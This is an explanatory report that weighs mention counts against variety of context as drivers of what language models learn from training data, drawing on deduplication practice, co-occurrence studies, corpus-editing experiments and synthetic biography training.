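# Does repeating a concept in training data make it influential? How mention counts compare with variety of context

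## What the question asks: mentions, contexts and influence

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of what it can say about the world comes from its training text. One concept may appear in that text thousands of times in copies of a single page, while another may appear a few hundred times across independently written textbooks, reviews, court opinions and forum arguments. Which concept influences the model more is disputed, partly because "repetition" and "influence" can each mean several things.

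### How a model learns from text

Developers call the main stage of training pretraining. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, write the quantity that training tries to make small, the loss, as

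$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{m}\sum_{i} \log P(t_{m,i} \mid t_{m,<i};\theta)$$

Here $t_{m,i}$ is the $i$-th token of document $m$, $t_{m,<i}$ is all the tokens before it in that document, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.9 adds about 0.1.

The training program updates the model's weights after each batch of text, rather than after processing the whole dataset. It calculates how to change each weight to lower the loss on that batch, then moves all the weights a small step. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes training the smaller model on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, which comes to nearly 1.5 million updates. A concept that occurs in 500 documents contributes directly to roughly 500 of those updates.

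The formula doesn't account for who wrote a document or whether the model has already trained on it. An exact copy adds its terms again, but those terms shrink as the model learns. Once the model gives a probability of 0.99 to each token of a text, another copy adds about 0.01 per token and hardly moves the weights. A new text that leads up to the concept differently is a different prediction problem, and the model may still be bad at it. This is a reason to expect diminishing returns from copies, but it doesn't establish how fast the returns diminish, since a model can partly forget a text between one copy and the next.

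### From exact copies to independent contexts

The simplest kind of repetition is the exact duplicate, a word-for-word copy of a text already in the training data. A near-duplicate differs from its original in a few places, such as a changed date or another page header. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) defines a "fuzzy duplicate" as a sequence of the same length with up to a set number of tokens replaced. For a tenth of the duplicated sequences in the Pile, a public training corpus, fuzzy duplicates with at most four replaced tokens outnumbered exact copies. According to the summary in *Merlin* (2026), the same work found that a near-duplicate contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. A researcher who counts only exact copies can therefore badly undercount the repetition that contributes to memorisation.

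A paraphrase restates content in other words but keeps the same angle and kind of text, while an auxiliary view recasts it in another genre or framing. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a paper on Direct Preference Optimization, a method for tuning a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the paper's derivation, a quantity that is hard to compute cancels out. A paraphrase would restate that sentence. Their auxiliary views include a textbook version that explains why the quantity cancels (it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers) and a question-and-answer version in which someone stuck on the algebra asks to see the steps.

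An independent context is a text whose author arrived at the concept separately, or discussed it without copying or rewording one source. Lee and colleagues use "auxiliary view" both for the tutorials and forum answers that people write after a famous paper and for versions they had a model generate from a single document. This report separates the two because evidence about variety of form is not necessarily evidence about independence. A program that turns one paper into a blog post, a textbook chapter and a forum thread produces three genres from one source and repeats its errors in each. If a rival laboratory reruns the experiment and reports it in the same format as the original, it adds a source but no new genre.

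### Copies on the web and copies in training

Before training, developers remove identical and nearly identical texts, a step called deduplication. To remove exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each document and drops any document whose fingerprint matches an earlier one. MinHash is the usual tool for near-copies. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words, computes a compact signature from those runs, and groups documents with similar signatures. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) keeps one document from each group.

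Deduplication can remove most of the documents in a dataset. The *Olmo 3* team started with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, so two thirds of the pool had been word-for-word repeats. Removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and a third pass cut long passages that recurred across pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes removing exact and near-duplicates, both within each source and across the whole mixture, and accepting some false matches to make the process faster.

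After removing duplicates, some developers put part of the repetition back, so a surviving text often counts more than once. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, gives web pages found 2 to 5 times a weight of 3, and the weights rise through 5 and 8 to a ceiling of 10 for pages found more than 1,000 times. The reasoning is that people tend to copy what is worth copying, but it is weak for the most-copied pages, which the same report finds are mostly disclaimers and terms and conditions. Penedo and colleagues also found that the most-copied pages were generally of lower quality, as were pages that nobody had copied, and they gave the greatest weight to groups of the size that their quality filters had cut least. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, offers weights that rise with the number of copies but caps them for very large groups. The *Olmo 3* team discarded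 the copy counts and repeated the pages that a quality classifier scored highest, up to seven times.

These tools compare strings of words, so a text that explains the same idea in new sentences doesn't count as a duplicate and stays in the data.

### Two invented concepts

Suppose a software company writes a 300-token legal notice that defines concept A and names it three times, and 10,000 client websites each post the notice word for word on a separate page. Concept B is an idea in sociology that appears in 500 documents of ten kinds: papers, textbook chapters, lecture notes, encyclopedia entries, news stories, reviews, interviews, blog posts, forum threads and court opinions. These documents average 1,200 tokens and name B four times each. Of the 500, 380 appear only once, and the other 120 are copies of 40 texts that each appear on three sites. Sixty authors tested B or made their own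 arguments about it, and the rest repeat what one of those sixty wrote.

| Measure | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on the web | 10,000 | 500 |
| Tokens on the web | 3,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Mentions on the web | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Documents after deduplication | 1 | 420 |
| Mentions after deduplication | 3 | 1,680 |
| Documents after reweighting as in *K2-V2* | 10 | 500 |
| Genres | 1 | 10 |
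| Independent authors | 1 | 60 |

On the open web, concept A leads concept B by twenty to one in documents and fifteen to one in mentions. In the training data, B leads by 420 to one, or by fifty to one if the developers reweight the data. B also leads in contextual diversity, the number of different surroundings in which a concept occurs. Adding more copies, however many, would not increase A's contextual diversity.

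The result for A depends on where the notice sits. If the 10,000 sites had pasted it at the bottom of otherwise different pages, a pipeline that compares only whole documents could leave every copy in place. The third pass in *Olmo 3* is designed for that case. It marks any repeated passage of 500 bytes or more and keeps at least one occurrence. So "10,000 copies" might mean one, ten or 10,000 exposures, depending on decisions that outsiders often can't see.

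### Senses of "influential"

Even when the exposures are known, a model might do several things with the concept. It might complete the exact wording of a source from its opening words, which is memorisation, or answer a question phrased unlike anything in its training text, which is extraction. It might use the concept as a step in an inference that no document spelled out. It might keep asserting a claim after a user has argued against it, which is part of what researchers on implanted beliefs call belief depth. It might also raise the concept when nobody has asked about it. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, reports that GPT-5, asked about coordination work in a team, immediately calls it "glue work", a term that one engineer's talk made popular. Finally, a model that controls tools might act on the concept.

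Repeating text in training data is most clearly linked to memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) grouped training sequences by how often they occurred, from 2 to 900 times, and measured what share of each group a model reproduced. The share rose log-linearly, so each doubling of the number of copies raised it by about the same amount. The effect on output can be very steep at low counts. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites a finding that models generate a sequence that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once.

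A change in training data that increases one kind of influence may leave another unchanged or reduce it. When Lee and colleagues replaced a document entirely with retellings in other genres, the model assigned lower probability to the document's own phrases but answered more questions about its content correctly. Gwern Branwen observes in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* that models know the Harry Potter novels well but treat their contents as fiction, so they never advise a person who is late for work to travel by Floo Network, the books' magical transport through fireplaces.

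Influence can also mean how much the model would change if a single document had been left out of training. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares models trained with a given text against models trained without it. Among frequently occurring examples, the difference fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. This is because a model can still learn from the remaining copies when one is removed. Each of A's 10,000 notices could therefore be nearly dispensable even if the model had learned A well, so a low score for each document does not show that the concept has little influence.

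### Writing for the models

Some writers have a personal stake in the answer because they now publish with AI models in mind. In *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) told other writers to treat AI systems as part of their audience, partly to teach them. Dan Kagan-Kans surveyed the practice in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* and traces all serious discussion of it to Gwern. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern argues that people who stop publishing are erasing their facts, values and preferences from future models. None of these essays reports a test, but they are useful for putting the disagreement in concrete terms.

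The exposure view holds that a concept gains influence as it occurs more often, and that variety of context is mostly a by-product of frequency. The blogger Scott Alexander considers an extreme version in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. If a model's opinion on religion were a weighted average of everything in its corpus, he reasons, his own essay on atheism would be "a drop in the ocean", and only somebody prepared to publish 5,000 related novels could shift the result. He doesn't claim that models work this way. He also considers a model that reaches its opinion by reasoning, which would make his essay unnecessary, and he expects companies' later training to override the corpus on religion. The exposure view has a mechanism, since every occurrence adds terms to the loss, and the log-linear rise of memorisation with repetition supports it.

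The opposing view is that a concept's influence depends mostly on the variety and independence of the contexts it appears in. Andrew Richmond, in a comment under Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* (2026), argued that he could never rival Cowen's influence on models by placing his own text beside Cowen's in the training data. Richmond wrote that Cowen is influential because a great many people cite him, talk about him and debate his ideas. Goedecke makes a similar point about blog posts, which models take in along with far more text by people discussing them. Gwern expects fiction to carry less weight because a novel helps to predict only texts like itself, while nonfiction helps to predict many unrelated texts. On this view, a concept matters to a model to the extent that it helps with predictions in many different places, so A's notice, which helps to predict only itself, would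 matter little.

Richmond's example doesn't separate the two explanations, though. An author whom thousands of people debate has more contexts and more mentions, so exposure could explain his influence equally well. Goedecke's advice has the same ambiguity, since he tells writers both to write more and to hope that others will repeat them. The comparison of A and B has this problem too, because B leads A on every measure in the table after deduplication. If a model performed better on B, that wouldn't favor either explanation. To separate them, an experimenter has to hold the amount of text fixed. For A and B, that would mean training one model on the notice 2,000 times and another on the 500 texts once each, for 600,000 tokens either way, and then testing separately for wording, recall and inference. Testing the effect of independence would also require a third model, trained on 500 equally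 varied texts that all derived from a single author.

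## Counting mentions in real training corpora

Training a large model several times on different text is expensive, so many researchers study existing models and corpora instead. When a developer publishes a whole training corpus, researchers can count how often it links two things, such as a poet and a birthplace, and check whether the model answers questions about that link correctly. The results are the best evidence for the exposure view. Models recall common facts far more reliably than rare ones, and recall rises steadily with the count.

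### Documents that name both entities

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions with short answers, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each question, they counted the documents that name both the entity in the question (Dante) and the entity in the answer (Florence). Each document counts once, however many times it names them.

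BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten training documents named both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. It answered over 55% correctly when about 10,000 did, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. Accuracy rose with the document count in every model tested, and larger models did better overall. These models are old, and they answered without access to reference documents.

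The number of matched documents is only a rough estimate of how many answer a question. Kandpal and colleagues read one matched document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A question with 10,000 matched documents may therefore have only about 3,300 that answer it.

Questions about rare facts might also just be harder. To check, the team looked at how human annotators did with the source page in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, while the models were least accurate on those. This control is imperfect because finding an answer on a page is a different task from remembering it, and the team suspects that shorter pages made the obscure questions easier. A second check is more convincing. When the question's entity and the answer's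 entity occurred together in fewer than five documents, neither entity's own document count predicted accuracy any longer, so a famous subject doesn't help much if hardly any text connects it to the answer.

The team then tested whether the documents cause the knowledge. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a filtered crawl of the web. They sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document that named both entities for any of these questions, and trained a second model on what remained. This removed about 30% of C4. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few documents, but the second model did significantly worse than the first on questions that had many. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, so part of the gap may come from shorter training.

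### Following mentions through training

Searching for a name misses many mentions. An article may name the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, once and then write "the Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) annotated English Wikipedia with the entity behind each such mention, using the site's hyperlinks, an entity linker, and a program that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. It identified 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. For 66% to 80% of test entities, the resulting index found more correct passages than ordinary text search did. Adding known aliases to the text search made it worse, because an alias like "Buffalo" also matches passages about the city and the animal.

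They trained twelve models on this corpus, the largest with a billion weights, and recorded which passages each model was trained on at each step. They then compared five predictors of whether the models answered correctly: the number of passages naming the subject, the answer, or both, and the Wikipedia page views of the subject and of the answer. The number naming both correlated best with accuracy, as Kandpal and colleagues' results would suggest. Accuracy reached 66% on questions about subject-answer pairs that often occur together, but was 7.4% on the whole test, which mostly concerns obscure subjects.

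A high count didn't guarantee that a fact would stay learned. Gottesman and colleagues tested a one-billion-weight model every 20,000 training steps and found that it forgot 5.2% of facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences, while it learned 8% of those with one to ten. Some of the forgetting is unsurprising, since a model can only forget what it has learned. But the kind of mention also seems to matter. Among very common facts, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of passages that named both entities, instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". This is a correlation, and the team proposes experiments that replace descriptions with names. It suggests that some variety in wording is unhelpful, because a pronoun gives the model less to connect the fact to.

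Facts that appeared more often in training were also harder to override with a prompt. The team put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and had the model complete "The capital of France is". The model repeated the false answer most readily when the subject and the true answer had rarely occurred together in training. The count therefore predicts both recall and whether a model keeps to a fact when a user contradicts it, at least when the contradiction is this simple.

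### How recall grows with each encounter

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, fitted a curve to the relation between encounters and recall. They trained eight models, of four designs and 172 to 432 million weights, on English Wikipedia, and counted the sentences that name both the subject and the object of a fact. A sentence containing "Boeing 747" and "Boeing Commercial Airplanes" counts as an encounter with the fact of who makes the plane, even if the sentence doesn't state it. To test a fact, they gave the model one sentence for each candidate answer and checked whether it assigned the highest probability to the true one. Their curve is

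$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the number of encounters and $F(x)$ is the probability of a correct answer. $L_0$ is an error rate that no amount of exposure removes, $x_0$ sets the error rate before any encounter, and $\alpha$ is how fast a particular model improves. The best fit had $L_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 0.88$, so a model has a 12% chance of being right about a fact with no matched sentence, through guesswork, related facts or mentions that the count missed. The slowest learner was a small model built on the GPT-2 design, and the fastest was a medium-sized one built on the Llama design. Putting their values of $\alpha$ into the formula gives these probabilities:

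| Encounters | Small GPT-2 model ($\alpha = 0.084$) | Medium Llama model ($\alpha = 0.120$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 71% |

The returns diminish quickly. For the Llama model, doubling the number of encounters removes about 8% of the remaining errors, and halving the errors takes roughly 320 times as many encounters.

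The curve fits common facts badly, though. On facts the models encountered at least 1,024 times, the Llama model scored 85.4% and the GPT-2 model 83.4%, far above the values in the table. On all rarer facts combined, they scored 32.7% and 26.2%. Their overall scores imply that only about 3% of the test's facts were in the common group, so the rarer ones dominated the fit. Something beyond the formula's power law is raising scores on common facts. Their answers may be easier to guess, or a fact that comes up a thousand times in an encyclopedia may also come up in more kinds of article.

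The results of the two Wikipedia studies differ on which facts larger models do better on. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts found in at least 100 passages and hardly better on rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues found the gains mostly among rarer facts, while small and medium models scored about the same on common ones. Differences between the tests may explain some of this. Gottesman and colleagues required the model to produce the answer, while Christoph and colleagues only required it to rank the true sentence above the alternatives, for which a weak association can be enough.

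### Why the counts can't separate mentions from contexts

Kandpal and colleagues counted documents, Gottesman and colleagues counted passages, and Christoph and colleagues counted sentences. All three counts rise when a concept gets more mentions or more contexts. In a corpus without duplicates, 10,000 documents that name Dante and Florence provide 10,000 different contexts, including biographies, guidebooks, lecture notes and reviews of translations. A count of distinct documents is arguably closer to a measure of contextual diversity than to a mention count.

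A little algebra shows why a correlation can't settle the matter. Suppose that recall depends on both the number of mentions $n$ and the number of distinct contexts $c$:

$$\text{recall} = a + \beta \log n + \gamma \log c$$

Suppose also that contexts grow with mentions in natural text as $c = k\,n^{b}$. Substituting for $c$ gives

$$\text{recall} = (a + \gamma \log k) + (\beta + \gamma b)\log n$$

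A researcher who plots recall against $n$ measures only the sum $\beta + \gamma b$. If $b$ is 0.8, the slope of ten points per tenfold increase fits both $\beta = 10$ with $\gamma = 0$ and $\beta = 0$ with $\gamma = 12.5$. Under the first pair, 10,000 copies of one page about Dante would have worked as well as 10,000 different pages. Under the second, copies after the first would not have improved recall.

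The removal test also can't separate mentions from contexts, because Kandpal and colleagues deleted all the documents for a question at once and both counts fell to zero. They could have separated the two by replacing nine tenths of the documents with copies of the remaining tenth, which would have held $n$ steady while $c$ fell.

Kandpal and colleagues ranked quiz questions by their document counts in each of five corpora, and the rankings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.97. Facts that were rare in one corpus were generally rare in the others, so the team expected little benefit from making training data more diverse by collecting text from more places. Their argument is about which facts a corpus covers, and leaves open whether a model would learn a given fact better from varied texts than from the same number of similar ones.

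### What regression can do

The number of times a word is mentioned doesn't fully determine how varied its contexts are. Some words appear mostly in fixed phrases, while others that are just as frequent appear in many different contexts, and a regression can use that difference to separate the effects of frequency and variety. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models, each with 124 million weights, on 5.1 billion tokens of deduplicated web text. They tracked each model's surprisal on a million tokens from text it hadn't trained on. A token's surprisal is the amount it adds to the loss, so lower is better.

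They measured a word's contextual diversity as the number of different words that appear near it, within 30 tokens, in the training data. A common word has more neighbours than a rare one just because it occurs more, so they fitted a smooth curve $g$ that predicts diversity $d_w$ from the frequency $f_w$ of word $w$, and kept only the remainder:

$$r_w = d_w - g(\log f_w)$$

A word with a positive remainder has more varied neighbours than usual for its frequency. The team then predicted how well and how early the models learned each token, starting with frequency and adding other features one at a time.

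Frequency alone explained 76.3% of the variation in when the models learned a token and 26.8% of the variation in final surprisal. The next feature, how well the preceding four tokens predict the word, explained a further 32.5% of the variation in final surprisal. Contextual diversity came fifth, adding 0.3% for final surprisal and practically nothing for timing. Words with more varied neighbours had higher final surprisal, and the models learned them later and were more likely to forget them.

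This is the most direct evidence from natural text against the view that variety, rather than repetition, makes a concept influential, but it's weaker than it looks. The regression entered frequency first and used only the part of diversity that frequency didn't predict, so any effect the two share was attributed to frequency. The 0.3% is the effect of unusual diversity among equally frequent words. The outcome measure also penalizes versatile words. Even a perfect model would have higher surprisal on "however", which can follow almost anything, than on "Kong" after "Hong".

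The results for people are different, at least for adults. Adelman, Brown and Quesada (2006) found that the number of contexts a word occurs in predicts word recognition better than its frequency does. Research that Chang and colleagues cite suggests that varied contexts help older children and adults learn words but can hinder young children, perhaps because a beginner faces too many possible meanings. On this measure, Chang and colleagues' models resembled the young children.

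None of this applies directly to facts. A word may have a new meaning or grammatical role in a new setting, so variety gives the model more to learn, but a fact stays the same in every setting. Texts about Dante's birthplace all give Florence but differ in almost everything else, which could help a model separate the fact from any one wording. Researchers can test this by training small models on invented facts and controlling how many phrasings each fact gets.

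### Editing the corpus and training again

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) removed training documents much more precisely than Kandpal and colleagues had. They used OLMo 2, an open model family whose developers publish the training data in order, along with copies of the model saved at intervals. They looked for facts, such as that Picasa is a Google product, that a model first got right at one saved point and then kept getting right. They then went back to an earlier copy, replaced every document in the next stretch of data that named both entities of a target fact, and repeated that part of the training.

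Replacing those documents lowered accuracy on the target facts, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the level a model reaches by always giving the most common answer, depending on the model and the stage of training. This suggests that those documents were not responsible for all the learning. The team then replaced every document that named *either* entity, which suppressed the learning completely. This second change affected 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 5% for the first. But accuracy on other facts barely changed, so general damage to the model is unlikely to be the explanation.

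Adding text had a matching effect. When the team moved documents naming both entities to earlier in training, the model learned more of the facts early, but not all of them.

One explanation is that documents about Picasa that never mention Google still contribute, perhaps by linking it to something that other documents link to Google. If so, counting direct co-occurrences misses some of the text that matters. But the team edited only the most recent part of the training data, and the models had already been trained on many of the same pairs. That earlier training could account for much of what survived the edits.

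The team also tried exam questions, which often have no pair of entities to count. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents a search tool ranked most relevant. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3% when they replaced documents found by keyword search, and to 59.4% when they replaced documents found by comparing meanings. Many of these documents didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from missing answers and how much from missing background on the topic.

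### Co-occurrence without the fact

A model can learn that two names go together without learning how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu showed this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) by finetuning existing models (training them further) on invented facts, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One set of texts stated each fact outright in ten different wordings, while the other only implied it. To illustrate with real places, a text in the second set might assign red to London, green to Paris and blue to Rome, and then add that the capital of France is green. London and Rome occur alongside France as often as Paris does, so co-occurrence alone doesn't identify the capital.

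Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, answered every direct question correctly after training on either set. The difference appeared when it had to use the facts:

| Test | Ten direct wordings | Indirect texts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Two-step question | 38.8% | 92.5% |

An example of a two-step question is "Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for?" Zhang and colleagues also compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The two probabilities were nearly the same for models trained on the direct wordings.

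The ten wordings were paraphrases that all plainly stated one fact, so exact duplication can't explain the weak results. Varying the wording wasn't enough here. The texts that worked better differed in what the model had to do to predict the next word. However, the colour puzzles are unlike most of what people write, and the team tested only these two kinds of text. The advantage was smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where the scores were 74.6% against 61.3% on questions that needed several steps.

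Another of their experiments shows that a low loss limits how much a model can learn from further repetition. Once a model has learned which names go together, it predicts the direct statements almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues reset the upper two thirds of the model's layers to the values they had before finetuning, which raised the loss again, and then trained on the same sentences a second time. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%, and two-step accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2%.

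### Choosing the more frequent name

How often a name appears in the training data can also determine a model's answer when the model hasn't learned anything relevant. Chan, Huang and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, 2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about fifteen times the area, but the training corpus mentions France about three times as often. They trained models with 163 million weights on web text mixed with a small share of worked comparisons, and checked throughout training what best predicted the models' choices.

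At first the models chose whichever country had appeared more often in their training data. This pattern peaked around step 200 and faded by step 1,000. The models then tended to choose by position, always favouring the first or the last country named. They never went on to compare areas correctly when the data contained no worked comparisons, or when these made up only 0.01% of it. At 0.1%, they started to do so at about step 2,500. At 1%, they skipped the position stage and started within the first 1,000 steps.

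Guessing the more familiar name is a reasonable strategy, since larger countries get more mentions (the correlation between the logarithms of area and count is 0.62). In the earliest saved copy of OLMo 2 32B, which trained on natural text alone, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. Eight of those asked for the smaller, poorer or otherwise lesser of two items, where the more familiar name is usually the wrong answer. OLMo 2 13B and 32B later learned to compare areas, but the 1B and 7B models never did.

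*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar change in models trained on speech to children. Early in training, co-occurrence counts explained much of how well the models connected words with the things around a speaker, but later improvements no longer followed the counts. Frequency still had some effect late in the training of Chan and colleagues' small models, which were more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name.

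To test whether uneven counts cause the habit, Chan and colleagues selected training text that mentioned every country roughly the same number of times. The frequency stage became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they also evened out the worked comparisons. The models also learned to compare areas sooner. But the team couldn't change the counts without changing the contexts. For example, cutting mentions of the United States may remove passages about American politics, and adding mentions of Madagascar may add passages about tropical fruit.

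## Small models trained on invented facts

In natural text, a fact with more mentions usually appears in more contexts too, so counting mentions can't show whether repetition or variety matters. Researchers can separate the two by inventing facts and training small models from scratch on text they write themselves, which lets them control how often each fact occurs and in how many forms. They can also use the loss formula to roughly estimate how much less a model should learn from a copy than from a new context.

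### How much another copy teaches

Before a model gives each possible next token a probability, it computes a score for each one, called a logit. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, its probability is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

When the token that really comes next is $c$, the loss is $-\log p_c$, which equals $-z_c + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \ \text{ for every other token } j$$

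Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the right token's logit in proportion to $1 - p_c$ and lowers each wrong token's logit in proportion to the probability the model gave it.

| Probability of the right token | Loss | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | −0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The change to the weights depends on the same errors. By the chain rule,

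$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_j (p_j - y_j)\,\nabla_\theta z_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest. If every error is close to zero, the weights barely move.

Suppose a model has memorised a short biography of an invented person, Anya Briar Forger. After the biography's words "She spent her early years in", it gives "Princeton" a probability of 0.99, so training on another copy of the biography produces an error of 0.01 on that word. If the model gives "Princeton" a probability of only 0.05 after "Forger's home town is", a page containing that sentence produces an error of 0.95, which is 95 times as large. Most training programs rescale gradients before each step, so the weights don't move exactly in proportion to the error, but a text that the model already predicts still contributes very little.

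A new context has this advantage only while the model predicts the wrong answer there. Once the model confidently predicts Princeton in any wording, another paraphrase teaches it as little as another copy would.

### Why varied contexts might produce one shared encoding

A large error means the model will change, but not necessarily in a useful way. If five texts give Forger's birthplace in five wordings, the model could learn five separate associations, each from one string of words to "Princeton". Or it could link Forger to Princeton once and learn in general which phrases call for a birthplace.

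The second solution takes less storage. If there are 200 possible birth cities, each person's city takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits to record. For 100,000 people, recording it separately for each of five wordings takes 3.8 million bits, while recording it once takes 0.76 million, plus the storage needed for the five phrases, which apply to everyone. The training updates should also favour sharing, because updates from different wordings all strengthen the link between the name and the city, while the parts that depend on one wording have less in common and may partly cancel. With a single wording, the loss does not favour linking the city to the name over linking it to any other clue in the text.

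This argument still needs testing, because a network with spare capacity could store all five strings, and training doesn't search for the shortest encoding.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. A sixth attribute, the city where the person worked, followed from the employer. A program turned each profile into a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers trained a model with 124 million weights only on these biographies. They then finetuned it on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half. The model had been trained on the second half's biographies but not on any questions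 about them.

They varied the wording of the sentences, their order, or both:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

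All five models trained for 80,000 steps, enough to cover each person's details about 540 times. A model with one biography per person trained on it about 540 times, and a model with five trained on each of them about 108 times. Because the mention count stayed the same, the rise in accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6% came almost entirely from variety.

More repetition did not make up for the lack of variety. A model with 682 million weights was trained on one biography per person, 1,350 times each, and still failed on the held-out people with every finetuning setting the researchers tried. They got similar results with a Llama-style design and with more natural biographies written by a Llama model.

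Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording. Five ordinary paraphrases, which keep the original sentence order, got the model only to 41%.

### Stored but out of reach

The model that answered 9.7% of questions had still memorised the biographies. Given the text up to an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token with over 99% accuracy. But it usually couldn't extract the facts when asked about them.

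To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2% until the word just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. With five shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100% as soon as the person's name had appeared.

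When the facts always appear in the same order, the employer always follows the person's birth date, birth city, university and subject. Those details identify a person as well as a name does, since birth date and city alone allow more than 13 million combinations for only 100,000 people. A model can therefore predict "Meta Platforms" perfectly by learning that whoever was born on that date and studied at that university works there. If a question gives only the name, that association doesn't help the model answer it.

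The breakdown by attribute supports this explanation. The single-biography model did best on birth dates, with 33% correct, and the birth date was the only attribute that came directly after the name. Repeating the full name in every sentence instead of "she" or "he" raised the classifier's early accuracy on employers to about 53%. Gottesman and colleagues had found a similar correlation in Wikipedia, but here the researchers controlled how often the full name appeared.

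Shuffling removes the false clues. Across five random orders, the attributes before the employer vary, and the name is the only clue present in every version. The employer doesn't need to come directly after the name. A given attribute appears there in at least one of the five orders for only about 60% of people, yet the model answered 96.6% of questions correctly.

Variety helps less if one pattern stays the same throughout. In another dataset, the researchers shuffled the sentences in pairs, so that the birth date always came before the birth city and the employer before the city of work. The models still used the first attribute in a pair to help predict the second. Going from one biography to five reduced this dependence but did not remove it. A thousand news stories that all introduce a concept with the same background paragraph might have the same weakness, however different they are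 otherwise.

### Other ways to make a fact extractable

The texts that state a fact don't have to vary if the rest of the training data teaches the model how to retrieve it. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, rather than saving them for finetuning, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though it had seen only one biography of each person. But questions made up about 80% of that training text, far more than in any ordinary corpus. The model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies, which the researchers compare to a pupil studying past exam papers to pass.

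They also took training text with one biography per person and added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each. The finetuning questions covered only the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the other people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own text hadn't changed. With the more natural biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding books and Wikipedia articles instead of celebrities gave no such improvement, and the benefit was smaller when the celebrities' biographies had a different format.

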